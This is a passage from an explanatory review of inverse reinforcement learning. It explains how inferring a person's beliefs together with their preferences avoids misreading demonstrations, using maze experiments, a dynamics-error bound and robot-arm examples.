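where ζ is the observed behaviour. Suppose the observer initially considers both preferences equally likely and gives Alice an even chance of knowing about the building. There are four equally likely combinations, and her visit to the restaurant rules out only one, in which she prefers the bakery and knows the way. In one of the remaining three she still prefers the bakery, so the probability of that is 1/3, instead of the zero that the standard assumption gives. If she later walks past the restaurant to a branch of the bakery that opens onto the street, only one combination is left: she prefers the bakery and did not know the way in.

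Rane and colleagues tested this with mazes in which some walkers overlook gaps in the walls. In the hardest case, the walker reached the preferred goal in only one of three mazes, because in the other two it could be reached only through the gaps. Standard IRL confidently inferred the wrong preference, while joint inference found the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% also inferred the right preference in this case, and at least 98% did in the three easier ones. People's answers correlated at 0.97 with joint inference and 0.76 with standard IRL. But each correlation is based on only four cases, and the instructions had warned participants that walkers might miss the gaps.

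They also cite a bound on the return that a learner can lose by assuming the true dynamics:

γ · R_max/(1 − γ)² · (largest difference between T and T̃)

Overlooking a gap gives a difference of 2 because all the probability moves from one outcome to another. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 180, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound therefore allows a serious loss but doesn't show that one occurs, so the mazes are better evidence. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane and colleagues argue more generally that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values.

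The argument applies to methods that compare a demonstration with the shortest path. If a person wrongly believes that the arm cannot reach over the laptop and so guides it around, the comparison will suggest that the person wants to protect the laptop. *GIFT* is more exposed to this error than *Masked IRL* because it infers the person's intent without an instruction.

Joint inference can correct such an error only if the learner considers the misunderstanding the person actually has. Rane and colleagues knew in advance that walkers might overlook gaps, but people can misunderstand a kitchen in very many ways. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) narrows the possibilities by assuming that people plan with a simplified picture of the task, because including each extra object takes mental effort. Its method infers from behaviour which objects a person tends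 to overlook, and its tests include a driving simulator.

Asking the person may be easier. Peng and colleagues say the ideal way to check a learned reward is to have a person judge the resulting behaviour. If the demonstrator is happy with a proposed path over the laptop, the original detour probably reflected a mistaken belief about the arm's reach.
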